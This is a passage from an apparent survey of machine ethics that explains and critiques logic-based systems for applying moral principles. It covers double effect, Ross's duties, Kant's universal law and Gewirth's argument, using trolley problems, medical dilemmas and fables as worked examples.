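The programs above are short because a person has already made the moral judgments, such as that a murderer at the door puts a life at risk and that an emergency takes priority over a dinner. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, find the same shortcut in earlier research. One program forbade intentional killing, for example, but its programmers had to state which outcomes counted as intentional killing. They also had to write a new program for every dilemma. Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to make these judgments itself, and they divided the task among four modules.

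The action model contains the starting situation and how events change it. It simulates each available act separately and works out what happens at each time step, including events that follow automatically once their conditions hold. The causal model, which like the action model contains no ethics, then links the events into chains. An event causes a fact by bringing it about, and a fact causes an event if the event occurred and the fact was a precondition for it.

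The model of the Good gives events a value. An event can count as good if it displays a value, such as helpfulness, or respects a right. The weight of each effect is the number of people affected, multiplied by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right involved. An event's total is the weight of its good effects minus the weight of its bad ones. Finally, the model of the Right applies a moral principle to the causal chains, and to the weights if the principle needs them, and labels each act "permissible" or "impermissible".

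Their test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Out of 100 patients:

- Alpha cures 15, kills 20 and leaves 65 unchanged.
- Beta cures 30, kills 25 and leaves 45 unchanged.
- Gamma cures 50, kills 30 and leaves 20 unchanged. However, 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

Berreby and colleagues ran eight principles on this case, first measuring the Good by helpfulness and then by the right to life.

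| An act is wrong if | Permitted, by helpfulness | Permitted, by right to life |
|---|---|---|
| it has only bad effects | all three | all three |
| its worst effect is worse than another option's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| its harms outweigh its benefits | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| another option has a better total (act utilitarianism) | Gamma | Alpha |
| acts of its kind do more harm than good overall (rule utilitarianism) | all three | all three |
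| it causes a killing (code of conduct) | none | none |
| it affects people in a way that was not its aim (a reading of Kant) | none | none |
| it fails the doctrine of double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but not as means, rules out Gamma because the deaths supply the organs. The most striking row is act utilitarianism, where the preferred treatment changes although the principle does not. Measured by helpfulness, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, which favours Gamma, the treatment with the most deaths. Under the right to life, every event that involves people without killing them counts as good, so a patient who stays ill counts as much as one who recovers. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, which favours Alpha, the treatment with the fewest deaths.

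This is a good argument for separate modules, since anyone can see that the definition of the Good made the difference. It also exposes a bad definition. By the right-to-life measure, a pill that did nothing for any of the 100 patients would score 100, the same as a perfect cure. The Kantian rule has a similar defect. It would forbid a drug that cured 99 people and left one unchanged, because nobody aimed at the effect on the hundredth patient. Berreby and colleagues say theirs is only one of many possible translations of these principles.

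The programmer still supplies the weights, the aims and the list of options. The list doesn't include giving no treatment, so the code of conduct leaves the doctor with no permissible option. Berreby and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework handles intention only implicitly and assesses one act per simulation. A doctor who runs all eight principles gets eight verdicts and no rule for choosing among them.

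### Ranking the principles, and judging other agents

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, supply such a rule. Like Berreby and colleagues, they distinguish a theory of the good, which sorts behaviour into good and bad, from a theory of the right, which identifies an acceptable option in the circumstances. Stealing is bad according to most theories of the good, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may steal an apple from a supermarket. Cointe and colleagues also give the agent desires, because they see ethics as reconciling an agent's desires with its morals and abilities.

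Their agent first forms beliefs about the situation and a set of desires. From these it works out which actions it can perform and which would satisfy a desire. It then applies the theory of the good, which has two kinds of entry. The first links an action in a situation to a value, so that giving to a poor person counts as generosity. The second rates an action or value, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good". The theory of the right then tests each action against several ethical principles and uses a ranking of those principles to choose the action to perform.

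Constant's murderer is their worked example. Agent A is hiding in B's house, and C, who wants to kill A, threatens to kill B as well unless B helps. B believes in preventing murders and in not lying, and also wants to avoid trouble with C. B knows three principles:

- P1: do anything possible that some moral rule or desire supports.
- P2: avoid anything that a moral rule forbids.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect.

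| B's action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| lie | passes | fails | fails |
| refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

B ranks P3 above P2 and P2 above P1. If only the top principle counts, telling the truth and refusing to answer are tied, and B faces a dilemma. If lower principles break ties, B refuses to answer.

This is a weak test of the ranking because refusing satisfies every principle and would win under any order. Double effect also, oddly, lets B tell a murderer where his victim is. Nothing in the example explains this verdict, because Cointe and colleagues treat each principle there as a ready-made function.

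Their program about Robin Hood uses the ranking of principles to choose between actions. Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and his morality favours generosity to the poor. Paul is the only poor person he knows. Robin's highest principle calls for an action that is possible, desired and moral, but no action is all three. Giving money to Paul is the only action that satisfies the next principle, so he should do that. Courting Marian and robbing Prince John satisfy only lower-ranked principles.

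Robin can also judge other people. Suppose Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin doesn't believe to be poor. In a blind judgement, Robin uses only his own beliefs and principles and finds Little John unethical. In a partially informed judgement, he replaces some of his information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and once Robin adopts these beliefs, he judges the gift ethical. In a fully informed judgement, Robin replaces all his beliefs, desires, morals and principles with Little John's, so he can check whether Little John lived up to his own standards.

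People make similar distinctions when they say that someone meant well but had the facts wrong. However, the program labels another agent unethical whenever that agent does something other than what Robin himself ought to do, so even a bystander who merely waited would be labelled unethical. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness, and they hoped to measure how far an act falls short. They also leave open how an agent would learn another's beliefs and principles.

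### Learning the balance from ethicists

Both frameworks depend on weights or rankings that a programmer chose. Susan and Michael Anderson, whose Nao robot carries medicine to patients, tried instead to learn from examples how to balance duties. One of their early programs, Jeremy, looked for the action with the greatest net pleasure. They abandoned this approach because it can sacrifice one person for the good of many, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given situation. His theory has no fixed ranking, so the Andersons needed a way to decide which duty takes priority.

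*MedEthEx* (2006) introduced the method for health care, and Anderson, Anderson and colleagues later explained it in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (2021). In one case, a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and she must decide whether to try again to change his mind or accept his decision. Three duties matter: respecting his autonomy, not harming him (nonmaleficence) and doing him good (beneficence). Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction), with 0 meaning that the option neither satisfies nor violates the duty.

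Ethicists then say which option is right in a few clear cases, and inductive logic programming looks for a general rule. This is a form of machine learning that takes positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for if-then rules that yield the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub and colleagues recommend it for ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read and correct. MedEthEx needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest of the 18 possible ones. The learned principle amounts to two rules:

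- Challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all.
- Challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would severely violate beneficence.

Any harm is enough to trigger the first rule, whereas the second requires a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons think this supports Ross's view that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. They also see it as a success for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit. But the program learned from ethicists' verdicts, so if those ethicists already agreed with Ross, its rules would reproduce his view.

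*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) generalised the method into a tool that extracts principles for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists. The Andersons checked the results with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's answers with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the method captures what ethicists think, though the system could share their mistakes because ethicists both taught and graded it.

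### The patient who skips a tablet

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, attack the method through one of the Andersons' own examples. A doctor has prescribed a drug that would make a patient slightly more comfortable if she took it at a set time. The system reminds her and she refuses. Should it notify the overseer? Hooker and Kim give these scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order:

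- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

With equal weights, the totals are −1 for notifying and +1 for staying silent. The learned principle gives a similar answer because nobody is harmed and the loss of benefit is mild, although it concerns challenging a patient rather than reporting her.

Hooker and Kim object that the system gets this answer only because ethicists supplied it. They say an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else, but the review cited in their footnote is weak support for this claim, because it mainly covers whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound. Their objection about disagreement is stronger. The Andersons would not let a machine decide where ethicists have no consensus,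 but a machine facing a dilemma can't always abstain, because doing nothing is also a choice.

They also object to the number given to autonomy. Imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, which raises its share price and benefits 10,000 people. If each benefit counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy must count as −10,001 or lower to outweigh them. If only one person benefited, −2 would be enough. They question why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people profit from violating it.

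This is a serious problem for any system that adds up scores across people. The principle learned in MedEthEx uses thresholds, and on a scale that stops at +2, the benefit to 10,000 shareholders could never outweigh everything else. But the scale also cannot distinguish a benefit to one person from the same benefit to a whole city.

Hooker and Kim also deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. She may not want the overseer to know, but this is a preference, and in their view only interference with a person's plans of action violates autonomy. They derive this definition from a Kantian theory of action rather than from intuition. If reporting her led to a loss of privileges she planned to use, the system would need her informed consent. Many patients would still feel that a machine that reports on them takes away some of their control over their lives, and a definition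 that leaves out privacy will not persuade them otherwise.

In their 2021 interview, the Andersons came close to answering Hooker and Kim's complaint about intuition, though they did not name them. Michael Anderson argued that ethics has experts, like any academic discipline, and that people who have spent their careers on it should understand it better than those who rely on partial and inconsistent gut feelings. Susan Anderson wanted applied ethicists who know the domain to take part in the learning. She had come to accept that public opinion should play a role in decisions about driverless cars, partly because people might otherwise reject a technology that would save lives. These are reasons to prefer ethicists' judgements to other people's, but they do not help when the ethicists disagree. For closely matched duties, Michael Anderson suggested picking either one when time runs out.

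The medical example may also be too easy a test to show which theory is best. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, argue that a machine needs only one duty, to secure enough expected welfare without necessarily maximising it. They report that their theory and the Andersons' duties lead to the same conclusion about when a robot may override an elderly patient.

### The ant, the grasshopper and the gun

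In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) compares the three main traditions in moral philosophy by applying them to the same simple model, based on Aesop's fable in which the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays. Each state in the model records whether an agent is alive, how much food it has and what season it is. Each transition between states is labelled with the agents' joint action and the values (life and pleasure) that it promotes or demotes. An agent chooses between work and play in summer, and in winter an agent with surplus food may have to choose between feasting and feeding one that has none.

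A consequentialist agent searches ahead through possible actions and scores their outcomes. If it scores only pleasure, it will choose to play, and if every agent does the same, they will all starve. Bench-Capon therefore ranks needs using Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which food belongs to the lowest and most urgent level, feasting together to the third and solitary play to the fifth. With this ranking, the agent chooses to work. This approach requires information about every state, every action and its effects, and the likely behaviour of other agents, as well as a way to score outcomes.

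A rule-based agent needs almost no knowledge. The designer forbids play in summer and giving food to idlers in winter by deleting the arrows for those actions, so the agent cannot break the rules and does not represent breaking them as an option. The designer must have all the necessary knowledge beforehand. This approach suits closed systems such as electronic marketplaces that offer software agents only legal moves.

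For virtue ethics, Bench-Capon had to invent an implementation. He defines virtues and vices as preferences among needs. An agent that puts its own higher-level needs above another's more basic ones is selfish, and one that does the reverse is altruistic. The agent builds arguments for and against each action, notes which value each argument is based on, and uses its preferences to decide which arguments prevail. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the grasshopper rejects playing in summer as irresponsible if that would mean ignoring the winter, as imprudent if it would mean gambling on being fed, and as selfish if it would mean counting on the ant to give up its feast. The agent needs to know its own priorities and judge which arguments from other agents to believe.

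Suppose the grasshopper has a gun, which the designer did not foresee. The consequentialist ant refuses to share its food and gets shot, because its model of the world doesn't include guns. The rule-following ant also gets shot, even though it acted correctly by its own rules. The virtuous ant can hear the threat, add it to its arguments and hand over the food, though it loses the food needlessly if the grasshopper is bluffing.

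Bench-Capon concludes that rules suit small, predictable systems, consequentialism suits larger ones that are still well defined, and virtue ethics suits those too messy for a designer to map. But Bench-Capon gave only the virtuous ant the ability to take in outside arguments, and it survives because of that ability rather than its virtue. A consequentialist ant that could update its map after hearing the threat would survive too, so the comparison partly measures the ability to take in arguments.

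The winter choice raises a difficulty for all three. A grasshopper that played because it was lazy deserves a different answer from one that had agreed with the ant to work in alternate years, and a first offence may deserve some tolerance. But both grasshoppers are alive and hungry in winter, so the model puts them in the same state. An agent needs to be told why the grasshopper is hungry before it can treat an excused absence differently from a broken duty.

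## How can a program judge an act by its causes and intentions?

A patient's death, like the grasshopper's hunger, doesn't show what led to it. One doctor gives a dying woman enough morphine to ease her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life. Another gives the same dose because he wants her dead. The act and the outcome are the same, but most people would call only the second doctor a murderer. A program that scores only outcomes can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a rule about doses.

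The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to distinguish intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. It permits some harms as side effects of an act, but not as the means to its goal.

### Five conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, break the doctrine into conditions that a machine could check. An act passes if:

1. the act is not forbidden in itself;
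2. its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a chosen amount, γ;
3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not have had to act at all.

They chose this doctrine partly because it seems to describe how people judge. They cite a large 2007 experiment in which people's answers to moral dilemmas fitted the doctrine regardless of their background or the order of the dilemmas.

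To apply the conditions, a program needs the moral status of each act, a record of what is true at each moment, a value for each effect, the agent's intentions, and a test for whether one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise the first four conditions. They leave out the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred if things had been different. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) addresses that problem.

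The record of events uses the event calculus, a set of axioms for reasoning about change. Its basic unit is the fluent, a condition that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "P3 is dead". Events make fluents true or false, and a fluent stays the same until an event changes it. Holds(dead(P3), 6) means that P3 is dead at time 6.

They extend this with operators for the agent's mental states and duties. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B and I express belief and intention in the same way. O(a, t, σ, φ) means that agent a ought to bring about φ in situation σ.

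"Knows" and "intends" have to be operators because ordinary predicates allow bad inferences. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, the program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is false. Intention works the same way. A woman who intends to hit a burglar doesn't necessarily intend to hit her father, even if the burglar is her father.

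### The switch and the footbridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their conditions on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley on track 1 moves one position per unit of time towards two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill P3. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3. Each dead person counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, and γ is 0.5.

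*Not forbidden.* The prover finds both acts acceptable on this point.

The net benefit is 1, because one person dies instead of two, and this is above 0.5. The published formula adds the values of the fluents that an act starts and subtracts the values of those it ends, for every moment up to a time horizon H. Taken literally, the formula would leave out the people saved, because their deaths haven't begun and so cannot end. It works only if prevented deaths count as ended ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the act, so the deaths in the two simulations can be compared.

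The programmers give the agent a duty to save P1 and P2. The agent knows its situation, believes it has this duty, and does have it. From these three facts, the logic derives that the agent intends P1 and P2 to live. The prover finds no proof that the agent intends P3's death, so both acts pass the intention test.

To test whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program deletes every background formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit still follows. With P3 deleted, the diverted trolley still runs down track 2 and the pair survive, so his death is a side effect. But when P3 is on track 1, deleting him leaves nothing to stop the trolley and the pair die, so his death is a means of saving them.

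The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push, as most people do. The two models contained 39 and 38 formulas, and no reported step took longer than 1.2 seconds.

The intention condition is weaker than its name suggests. The agent's good intention comes from a duty the programmers wrote in, and the agent passes the rest of the condition whenever no bad intention can be proved. The doctor who gives morphine and wants his patient dead would also pass if he had a duty to relieve pain and the program had no record of his wish.

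The means condition decides both cases, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect. It checks whether the good outcome would still happen without the person who is harmed, although the question is whether it would still happen without the harm. Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to treat a patient, and she catches an infection from him before he recovers. He would not have recovered without her, so the program classes her infection as a means to his cure, even though the infection did nothing to cure him.

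### A track that loops back

In a third trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one. The diverted trolley would return and kill the pair if P3's body did not stop it, so his death is now a means of saving them. Many people still think throwing the switch is permissible. For such cases, Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which allows an act that relies on a harm as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm.

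Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their formalisation covers triple effect, but they ran only the switch and footbridge cases. Simply dropping the means condition would not produce this weaker doctrine, because the switch and the push differed only on that condition, and the program would then approve the push too. To permit the loop and forbid the push, the program would have to derive that someone who shoves a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him, and nothing in the published model lets it do so.

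### Building an agent or checking one

Engineers could build an agent that reasons with the formalisation from the start, or they could add the formalisation as a layer that checks an existing system. The test is stricter if it covers a longer time horizon or if an agent must pass it at every moment or in every situation.

A checker needs information about a system's intentions as well as its actions. In one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and the same options, and each hits a dog to avoid a person. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies. A checker also can't infer intentions from utilities alone, because most people would value winning a million dollars very highly but few intend to win it.

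The checker must therefore have access to the system's intentions and prohibitions. Nobody can verify a system that exposes only its inputs and outputs, and asking it to state its intentions means trusting its answer. A classical planner is easier to check because its programmer gives it an explicit goal, which can be treated as its intention. Systems that maximise a reward are harder to check because they may have no other goal, and engineers would have to split their states into separate variables to distinguish good effects from bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord only sketch how to check both kinds of system, and their logic cannot handle uncertainty.

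### Supposing that the harm had not happened

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya approach the same cases with logic programs. In *Modeling morality using logic programming* (2016), they use a system called ACORDA to model several versions of the trolley problem. It relies on abduction, working back from a goal to assumptions that would achieve it. If the goal is to save the people on the track, the program can assume that the agent throws the switch or pushes the man. It then applies integrity constraints to discard unacceptable scenarios and preferences to choose among the rest. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* describes this as a program looking ahead into its possible futures.

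A constraint against using people as means is useful only if the program can recognise when someone is being used as a means. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya present a method, modelled on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, for working out what would have happened if an event had been different. The program first uses abduction to find background conditions that explain what happened. It then holds these fixed, changes the event in question, and derives what follows.

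In the push case, the pair would have died if the trolley had not hit P3, so the impact was a means of saving them. The impact in the switch case was not a means, because the pair would still have lived if the trolley had missed P3 on the side track. The test also correctly finds that the nurse's infection was not a means, since the patient would have recovered even if the nurse had stayed healthy.

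Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise these programs but think their language is too weak because it lacks operators for knowledge, belief and intention. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) make clear in *Counterfactuals in logic programming* that the procedure is also purely logical, so it cannot conclude that the pair would probably have lived.

### HERA and its causal models

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent) is a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, intended for machines such as companion robots. A programmer describes a situation as a causal model, which contains the possible acts and their consequences, a utility u for each, and the mechanisms that link them. Ethical principles are formulas, and HERA checks whether they are true in the model.

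*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sets out its definition of a cause. An act or consequence x causes a consequence y, written x ⇝ y, if both occur and y would not occur once we switch x off and leave everything else to the mechanisms. Its conditions for double effect include these:

- The act itself has a utility of at least zero.
- If x ⇝ y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0. A bad consequence may cause only bad ones.
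- The utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than zero.

If a programmer gives the impact on P3 a utility of −1 and the pair's survival +2, the total is +1 for both the switch and the push. In the push case, the pair would not survive without the impact, so a bad consequence causes a good one and the push is impermissible. In the switch case, the pair survive with or without the impact. The formula is stricter than the doctrine because it also forbids a bad consequence from causing a neutral one. A newspaper report of P3's death, with a utility of 0, would therefore make the switch impermissible.

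This definition of a cause fails when either of two events would be enough to produce the outcome. If the agent pushes two men and either body would stop the trolley, the trolley would still stop after removing one impact, so neither counts as a means. Philosophers have proposed more refined accounts of actual causation, and *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements one in answer set programming.

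HERA can apply several moral theories to the same model. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen add Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. A program can check separately whether an act uses Bob as a means and whether it treats him as an end. A person still has to build each model in advance. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises this as an important concern because the agent cannot revise its causal graph when it learns something new.

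Robots usually carry out sequences of acts, and individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. A care robot might take a patient's phone away to charge it and then lock the front door for the night, leaving her unable to call for help or get out. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extend moral judgement from single acts to whole plans. They consider principles including utilitarianism, a ban on all harm, double effect, and "do no instrumental harm", which permits bad consequences only as unintended side effects.

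The same method can check whether a formula is true of a plan and give reasons for the result. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a plan that is impermissible because it involves lying. The program reports "lying is bad" as both a sufficient and a necessary reason for the verdict, so a user knows which premise to dispute.

### Would the reasons survive if everyone acted on them?

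Under double effect, a program takes the agent's purpose as given and checks how the harm relates to it. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is instead a test of the reasoning behind the act. Under its first formulation, people should act only on a maxim that they could will to be a universal law, where a maxim has the form "I will do this for that purpose". Tom Powers considered how a machine might apply the imperative, but Dyoub and colleagues point out that he did so only in the abstract.

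Hooker and Kim, who wanted a machine ethics that does not rest on intuition, derive a similar test from consistency. If some reasons justify an act for me, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. An action plan C ⇒ A says that the agent takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for act A. A shopper's plan might be to steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. The plan of agent a is generalisable only if

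◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and ∀x means "for everyone". So the thief must be able to rationally believe that he could still steal the watch, for his reasons, in a world where everyone with those reasons stole. He can't rationally believe this, because shops would lock up their watches and he would no longer get away with it.

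*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) calls the filled-in formula a test proposition. Under moral theory, an act is ethical only if its test proposition is true, and researchers can use evidence to check whether it is. For example, they could ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft, or find out whether drivers would ignore ambulance sirens that sounded on every trip. A system can therefore learn facts from data without also learning its morals that way.

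The test can also rule out innocent plans. Someone might shop on Tuesday mornings because the shop is quiet then. If everyone with that reason did the same, the shop would no longer be quiet and her plan would fail. Under the formula as it stands, her plan is therefore forbidden, as the thief's is.

Kim and colleagues also require agents to respect autonomy, which means not adopting a plan that is certain to conflict with someone else's ethical plan. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking meets this requirement because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". Failing to brake is certain to conflict with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver should brake. That conclusion is sensible, but the same reasoning would permit an act that was very likely to kill someone,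 as long as a harmless outcome remained possible.

### Rights derived from acting at all

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They needed higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and all purposes as well as about all individuals. They also needed a way to represent "I", because the argument starts from the agent's own point of view:

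1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, meaning that nobody ought to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle verified the proof in under a second, and a companion tool showed that the axioms are consistent. However, the proof needed premises that Gewirth had not stated, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added. One is that if something is possible, it ought to be realised on condition that the agent necessarily regards it as good. Another strengthens "ought implies can" to "what ought to be ought also to be possible".

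A sceptic would object to the premise about goodness, because it moves from what I value to what ought to be. Isabelle can show that the conclusion follows from this premise, but that gives no reason to accept the premise. The premise about interference is odd for a different reason. Under it, something is impossible if and only if somebody interferes with it, so if an incurable disease makes a patient's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with her. Formalising the argument at least makes these assumptions easy to find.

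### Karli's three maxims

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, returns to Kant's first formulation with a system called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Most programs in machine ethics judge acts. This one judges an act together with its purpose. Karli, who plans to borrow money from Jan and never repay it, has this maxim:

For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

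Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. Olson adopts the practical reading, on which a maxim is wrong if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose did it. The logic first turns Karli's maxim into a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. It then checks whether a contradiction follows if Karli wills both this law and her own maxim.

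A few rules about rational agents make this judgement possible. No agent wills both a thing and its opposite, an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, acting for a purpose means believing that the act will cause it, and only living things can will anything. Everything else the program needs comes from background facts that Olson supplies for each case.

Karli's maxim is to get travel money by falsely promising to repay it. Someone else also wants travel money, so under the universal law that person makes a false promise too. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes Karli's. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so she gets nothing. This contradicts her maxim, which assumes that the promise gets her the money.

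Karli murders a rival to get a job. This secures her the job only if nobody murders her, and somebody else wants the same job. Under the universal law, that person would murder Karli, so her own crime would no longer secure her the job.

Karli plans never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, and nobody can stay alive without someone else's help. Under the universal law, nobody helps Karli, so she is not alive, but she must be alive to will anything. It follows in the logic that she must help somebody at some point.

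Olson also shows that the logic distinguishes strict duties from looser ones. The universal law defeats the purpose of the false promise and the murder, so Karli must never do either. In the case about help, the law conflicts with something any agent needs in order to will at all, so Karli has a duty to help, but it leaves open whom she helps and when.

Olson claims that the logic needs no built-in moral intuitions, only enough facts. But some of these "facts" are far too strong. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, Karli's own false promise destroys all trust, and the contradiction follows without any universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional cheating and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. He plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

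The verdict on a murder also depends more than it should on the murder's purpose. Suppose Karli hates Jan and kills her simply to have her dead. The universal law is then that everyone who wants a person dead murders that person. This law doesn't stop Karli from achieving her purpose, so the logic yields a contradiction only if the background facts include somebody wanting Karli dead. Otherwise, it permits the murder.

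The form of the duty to help is also awkward for a logic designed for judging people's reasons. Olson defines an obligation by negating the forbidden act and keeping the purpose the same, so under the formula, Karli must help someone in order to have leisure.

### What the act is called

All these methods start from somebody's description of the case, and a different description can change the verdict. The man who pushed P3 might say that he only needed a heavy body in the way and would have been glad if P3 had survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it affects how a programmer writes the causal model. Suppose that in the model the impact both stops the trolley and kills P3, but only his death has a negative utility. If we remove the death and keep the impact, the trolley still stops, so his death is not a means and HERA's conditions on causes and utilities permit the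 push. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual approach has the same weakness if the programmer tests the death and not the impact.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's cruder test avoids this trap, because deleting P3 removes both his death and his body. But it gets the nurse wrong:

| Case | Remove the person | Suppose the harm away |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | side effect | side effect |
| Push, with the impact as the harm | means | means |
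| Push, with only the death as the harm | means | side effect |
| Nurse who catches an infection | means | side effect |

The intuitive answers for the four cases are side effect, means, means and side effect, in that order, so neither test gets all four right. A programmer can repair the counterfactual test by giving the impact a negative value, but must first notice the problem.

Descriptions matter even more for maxims. Olson concedes that if the input truthfully describes Karli's act as "destroys a collection of cells", the logic may permit the murder. The background facts are about murder, so they do not apply to the act under another name. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to stop people from tailoring them to get the verdict they want, but people can still choose how to name the act.

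Hooker and Kim give a more developed answer, requiring an action plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons. For example, an ambulance driver might use his siren to get through heavy traffic because he is late for a meeting with his boss. He could describe his plan so narrowly that it would pass, since few ambulance drivers are ever in that situation. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time and can get away with it. That plan fails because the city would crack down if every driver followed it.

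This works for the driver because there is a fact about what he would do in other situations. It helps less with software, where a rule written for meetings with the boss really does apply only to those meetings. Hooker and Kim therefore treat the programmer as the agent and examine the programmer's reasons. They accept that people must identify the general plans before any test begins, though they regard this as a question of fact.

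Gewirth's principle needs no maxim, so nobody can tailor one, but applying it to an act still requires deciding what counts as interference. Olson cites the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill for the view that choosing the right description of an act probably takes moral judgement. If a care robot hides a tablet in a patient's soup, whoever codes the act as "giving medicine" or "deceiving the patient" makes that judgement before the prover runs.

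## How can a program tell what is required from what is admirable?

Standard deontic logic can express that an act is required, but it doesn't distinguish admirable optional acts from trivial ones. Suppose a woman sees smoke coming from a neighbour's house and knows that a child is inside. She must phone the fire brigade. If she also goes in and carries the child out, most people would call her a hero, though few would blame her for staying outside. Humming while she phones is morally neutral, yet the logic classes both the humming and the rescue as merely optional.

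Philosophers call acts like the rescue supererogatory, meaning morally good and beyond what duty requires. Paul McNamara, in *Doing Well Enough*, points out that the traditional scheme cannot represent such acts or distinguish what morality demands from what it recommends. Ranking worlds, as some logicians do to escape Chisholm's paradox, doesn't help, because if the woman saves the child in all the best worlds, then under that approach she has a duty to run into the fire.

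Act utilitarianism has a similar problem because it requires whatever does the most good. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection. Selmer Bringsjord, who proposed the hospital robots that act only on proofs, has applied it to self-driving cars. A car that always had to do the most good possible would have little time to take its passengers where they want to go.

### The least you can do

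McNamara's repair keeps the division between acceptable and unacceptable options and adds a ranking of the acceptable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* sets out the operators:

- OBp, "p is obligatory": p holds in every acceptable option.
- PEp, "p is permissible": p holds in at least one.
- MIp, "the minimum involves p": p holds in the lowest-ranked acceptable options.
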